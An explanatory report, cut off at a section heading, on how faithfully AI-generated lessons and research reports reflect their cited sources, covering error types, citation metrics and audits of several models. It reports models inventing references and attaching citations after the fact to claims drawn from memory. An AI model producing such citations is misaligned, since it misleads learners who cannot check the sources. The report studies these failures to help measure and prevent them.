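# Keeping AI-Written Lessons Faithful to Their Sources

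## What it means for a generated lesson to be faithful to its sources

A generated lesson is a text, slide deck, audio script or study guide that a language model drafts from documents in order to teach someone. The documents may be textbook chapters, journal articles, company manuals or the transcript of an older course. Schools and training departments want these lessons because writing them by hand is slow. In *Bespoke*, Puech, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 31 graduate lectures into 209 new videos for different professional audiences, at about $0.22 in model fees per minute of video.

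A lesson gets its authority from its sources, which the learner usually never opens. A lesson has *source fidelity* when, as a whole, it matches its sources in content, strength and scope, and preserves their disagreements. Checking for fidelity means going through the lesson claim by claim. A *claim* is the smallest statement in a lesson that someone can check on its own against a source. A source *supports* a claim when a careful reader of the source would agree that it contains the claim.

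### From many documents to one lesson

Most systems follow roughly the same steps. They retrieve documents, pick out passages, extract the facts that look relevant, and condense them into notes. They then merge the notes, draft the lesson, edit it, and often convert it into slides or synthetic speech. In a *source-grounded tool*, the user typically uploads the documents, and the model has instructions to write only from them. In a *deep-research system*, one or more model agents search many sources themselves and write a long cited report.

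Losses of faithfulness can begin with the search. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that retrieval usually ranks passages by similarity of topic, so a search for proof that a treatment works also brings back papers that refute it. If the search misses a passage, nothing in the finished lesson shows the gap. Extraction keeps the exact words of a source but can cut the sentence that limited them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) treats a snippet with missing context as a separate type of error. Condensing can lose more, because it also changes the wording. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) call summaries and snippets "lossy compressions" in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Dropping "in adults over 65" makes a summary shorter without making it read any worse.

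Merging can also lose information from the sources. In many systems, several worker agents each read part of the documents and report to a lead agent, which writes the text. Suppose two documents give different revenue figures for the same company and year. If one worker leaves its figure out, the lead receives only one number and no sign of the conflict, even though the workers' reports are accurate. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted conflicts of this kind and found that the largest loss came at the handover from worker to lead.

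Citations can go missing while the content survives. Hirsch and colleagues compare the passage of information between agents to a game of telephone, and they sort the errors in an agent's written output into four types:

- the sentence has no basis in what the agent received;
- the sentence rests on notes that had already lost their citations;
- the agent received cited material and wrote the sentence without any citation;
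- the sentence carries some of the citations it needs and lacks others.

Only the first type is a fault in the content. The other three break the trail that a checker would follow.

Teaching systems may also add material on purpose. *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models* (Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns textbook text into slides, then a narration script, then synthetic speech. In single-speaker mode, the script also adds research findings, historical facts and examples of application to help learners understand. These additions may well be correct, but they may not be in the textbook. A teacher reviews the output after the slides and again after the script, and so has two chances to catch a bad addition.

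Late edits are also risky because a tool may make them without consulting the sources. Google's NotebookLM, a source-grounded tool, can turn uploaded documents into a slide deck. Google's *New ways to customize and interact with your content in NotebookLM* (2026) invites users to send factual and stylistic feedback on each slide. But according to Google's undated help page *Generate a Slide Deck in NotebookLM*, the tool does not take the sources into account during revisions. If that still holds, a user who asks for a factual fix gets one that has not been checked against the documents.

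Converting a lesson to another medium tends to strip the remaining citations. Google explains that NotebookLM's chat answers carry in-line citations, and that a person listening to one of its audio discussions can look up quotes and citations in the notebook at the same time. But Google's *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM* describes how users can also download the audio and share it, and someone who receives only the file has no notebook to consult. Slides lose hedges in a similar way. The system in *DeepSlide* (2026) turns wordy text into diagrams, which have little room for qualifiers such as "may" when an arrow links two boxes.

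A final review by another model does not necessarily fix these problems. Rasheed and colleagues note that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they can confirm that a draft agrees with the notes and still miss what went wrong before the notes were written.

### Four questions that need separate answers

In an invented example, a care home asks a model for a training lesson on moving residents safely. The model works from 12 sources, including the manufacturer's manual for a hoist, the home's staff handbook, a sales brochure and three studies of back injuries. The lesson contains 200 claims, and 30 of them cite a source that does not support them.

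People who ask whether a generated lesson is accurate may be asking whether its claims are true, whether the cited sources support them, whether the lesson keeps the strength and scope of the sources' claims, or whether the model used the sources it cites. A lesson can fail any one of these tests and still pass the other three.

Suppose the handbook misprints the hoist's load limit as 250 kg when the real limit is 150 kg. The lesson repeats 250 kg and cites the handbook. The citation is right, the wording is no stronger than the original, and the model did take the number from the handbook. The claim is still false, and someone who relies on it may get hurt.

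Now suppose the lesson gives the correct limit of 150 kg but cites the brochure, where 150 kg is the weight of the hoist itself. The model misread the brochure and got the right number by luck. The claim is true, it overstates nothing (the manual gives the same limit), and the model did take the figure from the brochure. The only failure is that the brochure does not support the claim. This is *misattribution*, which means crediting a claim to a source that does not make it, whether or not the claim is true. More commonly, a model makes a true but unsupported claim when it fills a gap from its training. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes this in explanations meant to follow a textbook, where the added knowledge may be correct but a student cannot necessarily trace it to the book.

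Strength and scope are harder to judge because a lesson can mislead even when each sentence is accurate. In one of the three injury studies, back injuries fell after staff watched a training video, but in the other two nothing changed. The lesson describes and cites the first study correctly but leaves out the others. A checker reviewing each claim separately would approve them all, and the staff would still overestimate how well the video works.

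That leaves *reliance*, meaning that the model drew the claim from the source it cites. Suppose the lesson gives 150 kg and cites the manual, which has the same figure, but the model produced the number from its training and added the citation afterward. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from memory and cite a page that contains the answer, and its output is identical to what it would be if the model had used the page. They consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

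Whether a model relies on its source matters even when the text comes out the same, because sources change. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the limit to 120 kg and the home uploads the new manual. A model that relies on the manual will write 120 kg, but one that does not may go on writing 150 kg and cite the new manual for it.

### The kinds of error

The same invented lesson can illustrate the main errors. The right-hand column gives the question each example most clearly fails, though real errors often fail more than one.

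| Error | Example from the invented lesson | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The lesson cites a national hoist safety survey that does not exist | Support |
| Wrong source | The lesson credits the load limit to the brochure | Support |
| Unsupported detail | The manual asks for "regular" sling checks; the lesson has "every 14 days" | Support |
| Dropped condition | The manual lets one carer work the hoist if the resident can sit unaided; the lesson omits the "if" | Strength and scope |
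| False consensus | "Studies agree that the video reduces injuries", when two of three showed no change | Strength and scope |
| Unsupported combination | In one source hoists reduce fatigue, in another tired carers make more mistakes; the lesson concludes that hoists prevent mistakes | Strength and scope |
| Copied error | The lesson repeats the handbook's misprint of 250 kg | Truth |

Invented sources are the easiest to catch, since a checker only has to look for the reference. They do occur in teaching material. *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025) reports that the concluding sections of generated lessons consistently scored low on the authenticity of their references. Unsupported details take more effort to catch. One deep-research system that Hirsch and colleagues examined kept attaching invented, precise statistics to sources that did not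 contain them. A checker who follows such a citation finds a real page, possibly on the right subject, and has to read it through to learn that the number is absent.

When a lesson drops a condition from a source's claim, the error is easy to overlook because most of the sentence is still right. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) found that most of the models it tested stated scientific results more broadly than the original texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Course material can link correctly to a textbook passage and still misread the passage's conditions. For that reason, *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026), which describes a tutoring system built for a business school, separately checks the choice of source, whether the citation works, and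 whether the explanation is faithful to the source.

False consensus and unsupported combination both arise when a model brings several sources together, and both can be cases of *smoothing*. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines a claim as smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the whole claim is stronger or broader than the body of evidence warrants. The second condition makes smoothing hard to catch, because a checker who opens a cited source will find something that agrees with the claim.

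Unlike the other errors, a copied error can't be found by comparing the lesson with its sources, because the two match. Catching it requires knowledge from outside the source set, and a model that follows its sources more strictly will reproduce the mistake more reliably.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures of support that recur throughout the research. It defined them for search engines that answer in prose with citations.

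Citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ sentences that need a citation

Citation precision = citations that support their sentence at least in part ÷ all citations

If 10 sentences need citations and 6 have full support, recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the text has 12 citations and 9 of them are pertinent, precision is 9/12, or 75%. Readers meet statements they cannot verify when recall is low, and waste time on unhelpful references when precision is low. A text cannot score well on both measures by citing every page on the internet after every sentence, because its recall would be high but its precision very low. Researchers often combine the two in a harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 67% here.

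Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the outside world, however obvious. Their annotators judge a statement supported if a reader would accept it with "according to the cited pages" in front of it.

Precision depends heavily on how a rule counts partial support, and published rules differ. The formula above counts any citation that supports part of its sentence. Liu and colleagues count a partial citation only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone, as when one page covers the benefits of cycling for the heart and another its effect on cholesterol. Gao and colleagues, who replaced the human judges with a model trained to detect whether one text implies another, give no credit to any citation on a sentence without full support. *LongCite* (2024) marks each citation as relevant or irrelevant, which is closer to the formula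 here. Suppose that, of the 12 citations, 6 fully support their sentences, 3 support part of a sentence that stays unsupported as a whole, and 3 support nothing. Precision is then 75% by the formula above and 50% by either Liu's or Gao's rule.

Sentences and claims are also different units, so citation recall, which counts sentences, can differ from the share of claims that are supported. Suppose the care-home lesson's 200 claims are in 100 sentences, two per sentence, and every sentence needs a citation. The cited sources support 170 claims, or 85%. If the 30 unsupported claims are in 30 different sentences, citation recall is 70%. If they are paired in 15 sentences, recall is 85%.

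Neither measure tests whether the text is true or whether the system relied on the sources it cites. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could score almost perfectly by copying the top search result and citing it, even if the answer was poor.

### Why a lesson is a harder case than a research report

Most measurement of faithfulness so far concerns cited research reports. Readers of these reports often know something about the subject and may notice when a conclusion seems odd. Learners are among the people least able to spot a lesson's errors, because they lack the knowledge it is meant to teach.

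In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues gave 177 participants a statistics chatbot that answered some questions incorrectly by design. Participants also had an online textbook, access to search engines and a small bonus for reporting errors. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered the errors got 25 to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who did not, and the drop was larger for people with less prior knowledge. These figures may not carry over exactly to finished lessons, because they come from a chatbot with planted errors. But errors are probably no easier to notice in a narrated video, which moves on without waiting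 for questions.

Some mistakes are easy to notice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of generated feedback on statistics exams, gives an example in which the model rejects a student's answer of €0.30 because the expected answer was 30 cents. The student will probably see the problem at once. The study identifies convincing but wrong explanations as the greater concern, because they leave students with a false concept without anyone noticing.

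Lessons are meant to simplify, which makes it harder to keep them faithful to their sources. The system of Puech and colleagues checks how many ideas each plan asks a learner to absorb in the time available. In their running example, this check leads the system to drop a mathematical derivation from a short lecture for hospital staff. That cut is sensible, but a qualification such as "in one small trial" also takes up time and attention, and the check gives the system no reason to keep it. Kumoi and colleagues aim for spoken sentences of about 30 to 40 Japanese characters, which leaves little space for a qualification and even less for a reference.

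Ratings of lesson quality may not reveal the loss. Experts reviewed 92 videos from Puech and colleagues and judged 87% of them at least as good as a standard online course. The experts did not have the original lectures for comparison, so their accuracy scores reflect only the errors they noticed.

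## How often generated reports and lessons misstate what they cite

The direct way to check whether a text is faithful to its sources is to compare every citation with the source itself. Researchers have done this for tens of thousands of citations in model-written reports and answers, usually using another model to check them. Few have done it for lessons, so anyone planning a lesson has to start from the figures for cited reports and judge how far they apply.

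### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared 14 models, 11 of them commercial (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and three open-source. Each model worked as an agent with web search. It received research questions from a pool of 130 and had to write a report with citations in the text. Software then split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to their citations and downloaded the cited pages. Every pair of sentence and citation went through three tests:

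- *Link works*: the address returns a readable page.
- *Relevant content*: the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- *Fact check*: the page supports the specific facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

The link test needs no judgment, but to test relevance and facts, the researchers used a *judge model*, a language model that checks whether the source supports the claim.

For the 11 commercial models, links worked at least 94% of the time and 81 to 96% of the pages were relevant. The models did much worse on the fact check. GPT-5 Mini passed it for 39% of its pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 for 77%, and eight of the 11 models scored between 45 and 59%. Newer versions did not reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59%, up from 52% for Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, down from 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. The open-source models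 mostly failed earlier, producing a cited report for only 17 to 40% of their questions.

If a few links in a report lead to real pages on the right subject, that is poor evidence that the pages contain the facts the report cites them for.

### What the fact check counts as a failure

Onweller and colleagues call their result "factual accuracy", but their test only measures whether the cited page supports each sentence. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it, if the page never mentions the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. The published scores combine these outcomes, so they don't show how often the models contradicted their sources or how often they wrote something true but cited the wrong page.

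*CompareDR* (2026), another benchmark for research reports, keeps the outcomes separate. A judge labels each fact as supported, partly supported, contradicted or lacking enough material to decide. A page that fails to download does not count as a factual error, and citations are judged separately from facts. An editor would learn more from this breakdown, because a false sentence has to be removed, while a true sentence with the wrong citation only needs a better citation.

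The software's rule for matching sentences to citations also lowers the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the care-home lesson has this passage: "Back injuries are common among carers. A hoist takes most of the strain. The load limit is 150 kg", followed by a citation of the hoist manual. The citation may be intended only for the load limit, but the test checks all three sentences against the manual, and the remark about back injuries probably fails. The rule is defensible, since people often use one citation at the end to cover several sentences, but it penalizes a model for any general remark before a cited fact.

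Shortened source text could be a more serious problem. The judge in the relevance test sees only the first 5,000 characters of a page (roughly 800 words), but the paper gives no limit for the fact check. If the same limit applied there, a figure from the middle of a long document would have counted as absent, and the true rates of support would be higher. Truncation can't explain the low scores if the fact-check judge saw whole pages. The limit should affect relevance scores less, because the opening of a page usually shows what it is about.

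Each model probably answered about 30 questions. Every published success rate is a whole number of thirtieths (83.3% is 25 out of 30, and 16.7% is 5 out of 30), and 130 questions could not produce those two percentages. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge model's fact-check decisions by hand, but they don't name the model or report how often they agreed with it.

These doubts affect the size of the problem more than whether it exists. Even if half of the sentences counted as failures were true, a learner who followed their citations would not find the facts there.

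### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more research improves a report's citations. They varied the maximum number of *tool calls* (individual actions, such as a web search) that two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of sentence and citation pairs that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
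| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell by 62 percentage points, or 79% of its initial score, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, or 28%. The paper's abstract gives the average fall as "approximately 42%", which is the mean of the two percentage-point drops.

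The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, arguing that a model with more pages to combine attaches facts to the wrong ones more often. This is plausible and fits the effects of merging elsewhere, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. An agent that searches more may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. It may also put fewer citations in each passage, so the backward rule would test more sentences against each source.

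The starting scores in the first row also look unreliable, because the paper gives no citation counts for this experiment and a report written after two tool calls may well be short. Claude's 80.0% could come from as few as five pairs, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% from as few as 14. If so, one more failure would have lowered Claude's score by 20 points and GPT-5.4's by 7.

The depth experiment's scores also don't match those in the main comparison. In the main comparison, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 passed 48% of its fact checks. In the depth experiment, with limits of 70 to 150 calls, GPT-5.4 passed between 17 and 37%. Something other than depth, perhaps the choice of questions, must be affecting the scores.

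The downward trend still seems believable, since Claude's score falls at nearly every step, but the size of GPT-5.4's decline is much less certain. The experiment also did not vary the number of documents a person gives the model, though lessons are more often written from documents supplied that way. Even so, it undercuts the assumption that a lesson becomes more reliable as its model reads more.

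### Earlier audits of cited answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of an audit using SourceCheckup, a system that generates medical questions, collects a model's answers with their sources, breaks the answers into statements and checks each statement against the sources. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an account of the first version, describes a test of five leading models with 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Most of the models did poorly at producing relevant sources. SourceCheckup's judgments agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other, so this audit deserves more weight than most.

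*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also notes from SourceCheckup that answers with valid links could still lack full support, even when the model retrieved documents before writing. Full support is a demanding standard because one unsupported statement is enough for an answer to fail. If each statement has a 90% chance of being supported and errors are independent, only about 35% of ten-statement answers will be fully supported, and a lesson with 200 claims will almost never be.

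*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined nine public search and research tools in August 2025, using 303 questions. A little over half the questions concerned public debates, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the rest. For each answer, the researchers made a grid with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source, and marked which sources each statement cited. In a second grid of the same shape, GPT-5 marked which sources supported each statement.

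Comparing the grids gives *citation accuracy*, the share of citations whose source supports the statement. The support grid also shows how many relevant statements no listed source supports. This separates two faults that Onweller and colleagues count together. If a statement cites the wrong source but another listed source supports it, an editor can correct the reference, whereas a statement that no listed source supports is itself in doubt.

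For the five tools running in a deep-research mode or its equivalent, citation accuracy ranged from 50% for Gemini to 79% for GPT-5. (The paper's text gives 40% for Gemini, and its abstract gives a range of 40 to 80%.) The share of statements that were unsupported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity.

In the second set of figures, the citation accuracy results are usable as a rough range, but the unsupported rates for particular tools are not reliable enough to guide a choice of product. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% means three or four accurate citations per report. Yet an unsupported rate of 97.5% means that almost none of the relevant statements had support. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had marked as irrelevant to the question,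 which would be strange. GPT-5's deep-research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three different measures, which is also odd. The judge's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 over 100 checks).

Perplexity published the benchmark *DRACO* (2026), which has 100 tasks adapted from its users' requests. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, averaging about 39 items, and a judge model marked each item as met or unmet. About five items per task concern citations, mainly whether the report cites the primary documents. The seven systems tested earned between 42% and 65% of the available points for citation quality. Perplexity's own system came first in this and every other category.

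*DRACO*'s scores are low partly because its tasks were chosen and revised to be hard. They started as difficult requests, which Perplexity identified by signs that the user was unhappy with an answer. If Perplexity's system scored above 90% on a task, the task went back to the experts for revision. About 45% of the tasks were sent back this way. *DRACO* is better evidence of how writing and sourcing compare within the same reports. The top system scored 90% for presentation but 65% for citations, so good writing was a poor guide to good sourcing.

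### Links to pages that never existed

A citation can also point to a source that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often this happens with web addresses by testing the links in reports and answers from ten models. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

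Between 5 and 18% of the links failed, depending on the model, and between 3 and 13% appeared to be invented. The second estimate can be too high or too low, because the archive misses some real pages and keeps copies of some error pages. For four OpenAI models with web search, none of the dead links had an archived copy, which suggests that the models made up those addresses rather than finding them by searching. For OpenAI's deep-research agent, about two thirds of the dead links had once led to real pages.

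The two deep-research agents in the study together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The higher rate comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for ordinary search, so the combined figure doesn't show that deep research causes invention. How a system handles web addresses seems to matter more than how much research it does.

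The share of dead links also varies by subject. In a second test, Rao and colleagues gave three newer models questions from 32 academic and professional fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead 4% of the time in mathematics and 17% of the time in healthcare. A hospital that commissions training material can expect a higher share of dead links than these models' averages.

Dead links are at least easy to fix. When the researchers gave the same three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. The tool tests only whether a link opens, so a replacement page may still not support the sentence that cites it. The high link scores in *Cited but Not Verified* show that a working link is weak evidence of such support.

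### Why the rates differ

The results look as if they should line up, but each audit counts something different.

| Audit | Unit | Judge | Models and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence and citation pair, with citations extended backward | Unnamed model | 11 commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6; 2026 | 39–77% supported |
| SourceCheckup, first version | Statement and source pair | Model, compared with physicians | Five leading models; 2024 | Most struggled to produce relevant sources |
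| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citation on a statement | GPT-5 | Five deep-research tools; August 2025 | 50–79% of citations accurate |
| *DRACO* | Weighted checklist item | Gemini 3 Pro | Seven systems, including Claude Opus 4.6; February 2026 | 42–65% of citation points |
| Rao and colleagues | Web address | Link test and web archive | Ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; 2026 | 3–13% probably invented |

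The same paragraph can score well or badly depending on the unit being checked. Suppose the care-home lesson has four sentences on hoists, with one citation of the manual after the last. The manual supports the second and fourth sentences and doesn't cover the other two. Rao and colleagues would find no error, because the link works. The paragraph would also meet a checklist item in the style of *DRACO*, such as "cites the manufacturer's manual". Narayanan Venkit and colleagues would report 100% citation accuracy, because the only citation is correct, but also 50% unsupported statements if the lesson lists no other source. Onweller and colleagues would extend the citation to all four sentences and report 50% support. The paragraph would fail a standard that required full support for the whole answer.

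The choice of judge can affect the score as much as the choice of unit. *DRACO* scored the same systems with three different judge models. The top system's overall score was 50% with GPT-5.2, 71% with Gemini 3 Pro and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That spread is nearly as wide as the 29 points between the best and worst deep-research tools in *DeepTRACE*'s citation accuracy table. The same system ranked first under all three judges, so these benchmarks are more trustworthy for ranking systems than for estimating how many errors a reader will encounter.

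Missing citations are a further problem. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source research agents scored about 5 and 1 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely tied a claim to any source. One of them, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, still led the open-source group on factuality and writing quality. A test that checks only existing citations would miss most of this problem.

Some measures of report quality depend little on citations. *DRBench Pro* (2026) mainly scores how much of a structured body of knowledge a report covers, so a report with careless sourcing can still score high. Similarly, Rao and colleagues found that the agent with the highest rate of invented links also had one of the top quality scores on the benchmark that supplied their questions.

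Error rates also depend on whether the model had documents to work from. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references in neurocritical care, tested models without retrieval and with a single simple prompt. Its limitations section describes this setup as a conservative baseline that does not reflect optimized use. Rates from such tests are poor predictors of the error rate for a tool that is given the documents.

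For someone making lessons, the result from Onweller and colleagues is probably the most relevant of these, since it concerns whether specific sentences match specific pages. The test was harsh, and it covered models that worked on the open web and have since had successors. A source-grounded tool with a dozen good documents has an easier job and should do better, but only tests on lessons can show by how much.

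### What studies of lessons have measured

The 15 lessons in *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* come fairly close to the care-home case because GPT-4o wrote them from research articles on tutoring that a lesson designer had chosen. The lessons train new mathematics tutors on three topics, including how to encourage students to seek help. The researchers tried five ways of dividing up the work, from writing the whole lesson at once to writing each of its five sections separately. Two experienced tutors rated every lesson on 17 criteria.

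Only one of the 15 lessons had authentic references. The model invented references even though the articles in its prompt contained real ones it could have copied. Retrieval gave it relevant material to write about but did not ensure that its reference list came from that material.

The three lessons written in three parts had the best overall ratings, averaging 14.7 out of 17, but all three failed on references. All 15 lessons passed for their use of examples. The lesson designers who reviewed the three-part versions complained that the instructions sometimes had so many citations that the main point was hard to find. A learner could easily take the many citations as a sign of careful research.

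GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better. Each lesson passed or failed on its references as a whole, so the study doesn't give the share of references that were invented. The rubric also didn't assess whether the claims in the lesson matched the articles.

Google's experiments with Learn Your Way, a platform described in *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2025), come closer to measuring fidelity. The model first rewrites a textbook passage for the learner's grade level and replaces some examples with ones that suit the learner's interests, so an example of Newton's third law might involve basketball. It then turns the rewritten text into slides, a narrated lesson, an audio conversation and a mind map, and adds quizzes and illustrations.

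The team tested the platform on ten texts from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, using three combinations of grade level and interest for each. Three education experts rated every component. For accuracy, they gave 1 if the content was consistent with the source and did not misrepresent its concepts, 0.5 if it had minor inaccuracies or left out some concepts, and 0 if it contradicted the source or had major inaccuracies. Full marks for coverage required all the key concepts, but under the rubric "immaterial details may be omitted to support learnability".

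The experience as a whole scored above 0.90 on every criterion, and illustrations scored lowest among the components. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that every format and feature averaged at least 0.9 on every criterion.

A score of 0.9 is an average of raters' scores, not the share of claims that were right. A component that appears every time gets 90 ratings (ten texts × three combinations × three raters). The average is 0.9 if raters found minor problems in 18 cases, or major errors in nine, and no problems in the rest. Because a rater gives one score to a whole set of slides, one wrong number among 50 correct statements may barely affect the score. The coverage rule also lets raters decide which details are immaterial, and they could judge a qualification such as "in adults over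 65" either way.

Still, this is encouraging evidence. The experts mostly approved of what they saw, and unlike the raters of Puech and colleagues' videos, they had a definition of accuracy that referred to the source.

Heldreth and colleagues also tested whether students learned from the platform. They randomly assigned 60 students aged 15 to 18 to study one chapter on the adolescent brain, half with Learn Your Way and half with a PDF. On a test immediately afterward, the Learn Your Way group averaged 9.2 out of 12 and the PDF group 8.2. On a second test three to seven days later, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0 out of 6.

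The advantage is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction, and got p-values of about 0.03. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The Learn Your Way students also studied for nearly nine minutes longer on average. The researchers found no significant effect of study time on scores, but with 30 students in each group they could have missed one. Everyone in the Learn Your Way group also took its practice quizzes, and the PDF had none, so the gain may come more from the quizzes than from the rewritten text.

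The experiment is indirect evidence about fidelity. An expert wrote the test questions about the chapter, so a platform that badly distorted the main points would probably have lowered its students' scores. But a wrong date or a missing qualification in a part the test didn't cover would not have affected the scores.

The bigger limit is that Learn Your Way transforms one vetted text at a time. The model never has to choose between sources, reconcile two figures or decide which document a sentence came from. A lesson that combines sources is most likely to go wrong at those steps, and a high score on a single OpenStax chapter doesn't measure them.

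These studies of lessons do not measure the figure that would be most useful to the care home, which is the share of claims in a lesson merged from several documents that are supported by those documents. To measure it, researchers would need to choose a fixed set of sources, list every claim in the lesson and have readers check each claim against the sources, counting separately the claims that are contradicted, absent or only partly supported. Until someone does that across many lessons, a training department that merges sources would be wise to plan for error rates closer to those of cited reports than to those of Learn Your Way.

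## How merging sources changes what they say

Most of these audits compare each citation with the page it cites, so they miss some of the errors that merging causes. In the care-home example, the sentence "Training videos reduce back injuries" would score 100% for both citation recall and citation precision if it cited only the study in which injuries fell and left out the two that found no change.

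Citing all three studies wouldn't necessarily expose the problem, because many automatic tests pool the sources and accept a claim if any one of them supports it.

Support checks are also poor at catching wording that is slightly too strong. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 198 pairs of claims in which both claims cite the same passage but the passage justifies only the weaker one. One passage estimates that each person with Ebola infects about 1.5 to 2.0 others, and the stronger claim gives the figure as 2.0. Another describes a trial in children, and the stronger claim covers patients in general. When asked simply whether the passage supported the claim, four judge models failed to rate the justified claim higher in 47% of comparisons (a tie counted as a failure). When asked about the strength of the wording, they failed in 24.5%. The pairs are deliberately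 close calls, so these percentages don't measure how often real lessons overstate their sources, but they suggest that a lesson could overstate many of its sources and still pass.

### Changes that begin with a single source

Models often broaden a finding while they summarize one document, before any merging takes place. Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models between 2024 and March 2025, so their figures describe systems that are now old. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three kinds of change:

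- *From the people studied to a general statement.* In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- *From past to present tense.* Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats in one study. In the summary, it "does not significantly increase" them.
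- *From description to advice.* One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet". The summary recommended considering it as a preferred diet.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. When models summarized the same abstracts, 76 to 93% of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries and 46 to 87% of DeepSeek's had one, depending on the prompt. The Claude models' rates ranged from 19 to 40% and did not differ significantly from the rate in the originals. For full articles, summaries by three of the other models had nearly five times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with summaries experts had written for a medical publication.

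These counts measure changes in form, which aren't always errors. A lesson can hardly avoid the present tense, and research outside the abstract may justify some of the broader statements. The study's result on prompts is more useful to someone writing lessons. Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

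Newer work finds a similar loss of caution. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models changed the certainty of texts they rewrote even when the new version was similar in length and meaning. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) examined clinical text and found that the most common error was deleting the hedge, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia". A standard measure of text similarity scored all the outputs at around 82%, so the scores did not show that the diagnosis had changed.

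A lesson usually goes through several rewrites, as notes, a draft and an edited version, and each one can drop a hedge such as "may". Medical sources contain more hedges than most, so rewriting can remove more of them. The chest X-ray reports in *From 'May' to 'Is'* had 4.8 hedging expressions per 100 words, three times as many as its science-communication texts.

### False consensus

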